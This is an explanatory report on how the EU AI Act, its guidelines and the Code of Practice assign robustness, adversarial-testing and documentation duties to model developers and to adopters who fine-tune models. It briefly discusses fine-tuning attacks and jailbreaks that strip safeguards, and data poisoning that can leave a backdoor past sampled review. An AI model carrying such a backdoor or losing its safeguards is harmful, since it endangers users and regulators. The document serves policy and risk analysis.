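The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that overlaps with foundation models but isn't identical to them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as one if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that doesn't meet these criteria can still qualify if it is general enough. Encoders such as CLIP and Virchow2 produce embeddings, so they don't meet the usual test. Much of the best evidence on robustness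 comes from models like these, which the Act may not cover.

The Act places most duties on the "provider", which for a model is normally its developer. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. This includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its provider allows
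- its architecture, and the formats of its inputs and outputs
- instructions for integrating it into a product
- the type and origin of its training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected them

Information about the data's origin could help an adopter judge whether a test set overlaps with the training data. But a developer could apparently supply everything on this list without having tested the model on misspelt questions. The law requires developers to provide the information, but leaves testing for robustness to ordinary changes to their judgement.

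Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from this duty if they publish the weights and don't charge for the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk must test them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must evaluate the model with standard protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, and all of these duties apply to open-source models too.

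"Adversarial testing" here covers any determined attempt to make the model do harm, not just the search for tiny changes to an image. Its purpose is narrower, though, because it targets systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of human control. A model that reads blurred scans badly would not normally pose such a risk.

The Act doesn't spell out how to run these tests, but the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign still has the legal duties and must show that its own methods are adequate. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

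Several of the Code's commitments concern modified models directly:

- The word "model" covers different versions of the same model, including fine-tuned ones and ones with few or no safeguards.
- Safeguards have to withstand adversarial pressure, for which the Code gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks as examples. What counts as enough depends partly on how the provider releases the model.
- Evaluators have to bring out the model's full abilities, with fine-tuning as one of the suggested methods. They must at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse it.
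- If further post-training materially changes what a model can do or tends to do, the provider has to update its risk report. When the change is deliberate, the provider must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss is the kind of test these commitments describe, but the Code doesn't set a number of training steps or a budget. It gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, and otherwise leaves the provider to judge what a capable attacker could do. Outside evaluators provide some check on that judgement, since signatories normally have to involve them and give them adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

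Poisoned data get less attention. The Code suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as one way to gather information about a risk. Its security measures include checking the data for tampering to prevent sabotage, though a signatory may use another method that achieves the same goal. A signatory could review a random sample of documents in good faith and still release a model with a backdoor, because the sample would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

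### When an adopter becomes a model provider

An adopter that fine-tunes a general-purpose model doesn't usually take on a model provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it has those duties only if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

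One third is a very high threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' hostile fine-tuning used only about 0.05% as many tokens as pretraining, and Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used just 100 examples. The threshold serves its purpose of keeping paperwork away from small companies, but it gives almost no indication of whether a modified model is still safe.

The threshold applies only to adopters. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that when the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result counts as part of the same model's life cycle. The developer stays responsible for it, however much computing power the fine-tuning used.

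### The separate duty on high-risk systems

The AI Act's general robustness requirement applies to finished systems with certain uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Article 15 requires these high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, the system's provider must also guard against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial inputs.

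These duties depend on the system's purpose, regardless of the model it contains. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model will normally be the tool's provider, so Article 15 will apply to that company.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products.

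Systems already on the market when the rules start will fall under them only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore sell a diagnostic program in July 2028 and, if it made no significant changes to its design, never have to meet Article 15, though medical-device law would still apply.

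American rules for health software are less specific. Xian and colleagues found that the HTI-1 rule, from the federal office for health information technology, mainly covers transparency about predictive tools that support medical decisions and has no detailed robustness requirements. They also considered the AI Act too general, which is one reason they want robustness specifications to inform future standards.

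### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical discussions with providers before using these powers. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, sets out how it evaluates models and appoints outside experts.

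The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their evaluation and safety duties. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic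 for answers about their models' risks.

A request for information does not mean that a regulator has found a company in breach of the law. The early focus on cybersecurity suggests that regulators won't soon ask how a model performs on sketches or on slides from a new hospital.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a new dedicated channel through which companies that build on general-purpose models can report providers they believe have broken the rules. This could help an adopter whose supplier won't provide the required documentation.

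### Who has to do what

In the EU, responsibility for the main checks currently divides like this:

| Check or duty | Status | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing adopters about capabilities and limitations | Legally binding, with an exemption for some open-source models | Developer of a general-purpose model |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing for systemic risks | Legally binding | Developer of a model with systemic risk |
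| Testing safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, as the Code describes | Voluntary method of meeting a binding duty | Developer that signs the Code |
| Robustness of a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of the system, often the adopter |
| Robustness specifications, embedding stability, tests on shifted data, trigger searches and trial adaptations | Recommended by researchers | Developer or adopter, depending on access |

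The last row contains most of the checks that can reveal an ordinary weakness before adaptation. The AI Act doesn't require any of them by name, but a developer may still need some of them to meet a binding duty. A trial adaptation, for example, is an obvious way to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

This leaves a gap between developer and adopter. Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant to sort job applications and, without noticing, makes it more biased or more willing to follow harmful instructions. The developer tested a different set of weights. The company used far too little computing power to count as a model provider, and the high-risk rules won't apply to its tool until December 2027. Discrimination law and other existing laws apply in the meantime, but they don't specifically require the company to repeat the developer's tests after fine-tuning, so it has to decide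 to do that itself.

An adopter can also use its contract to get more information than the law guarantees. It could ask for results on each kind of shift, a description of the attacks the developer tried, and notice before the developer changes the model. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 regulation added fines for companies that don't.
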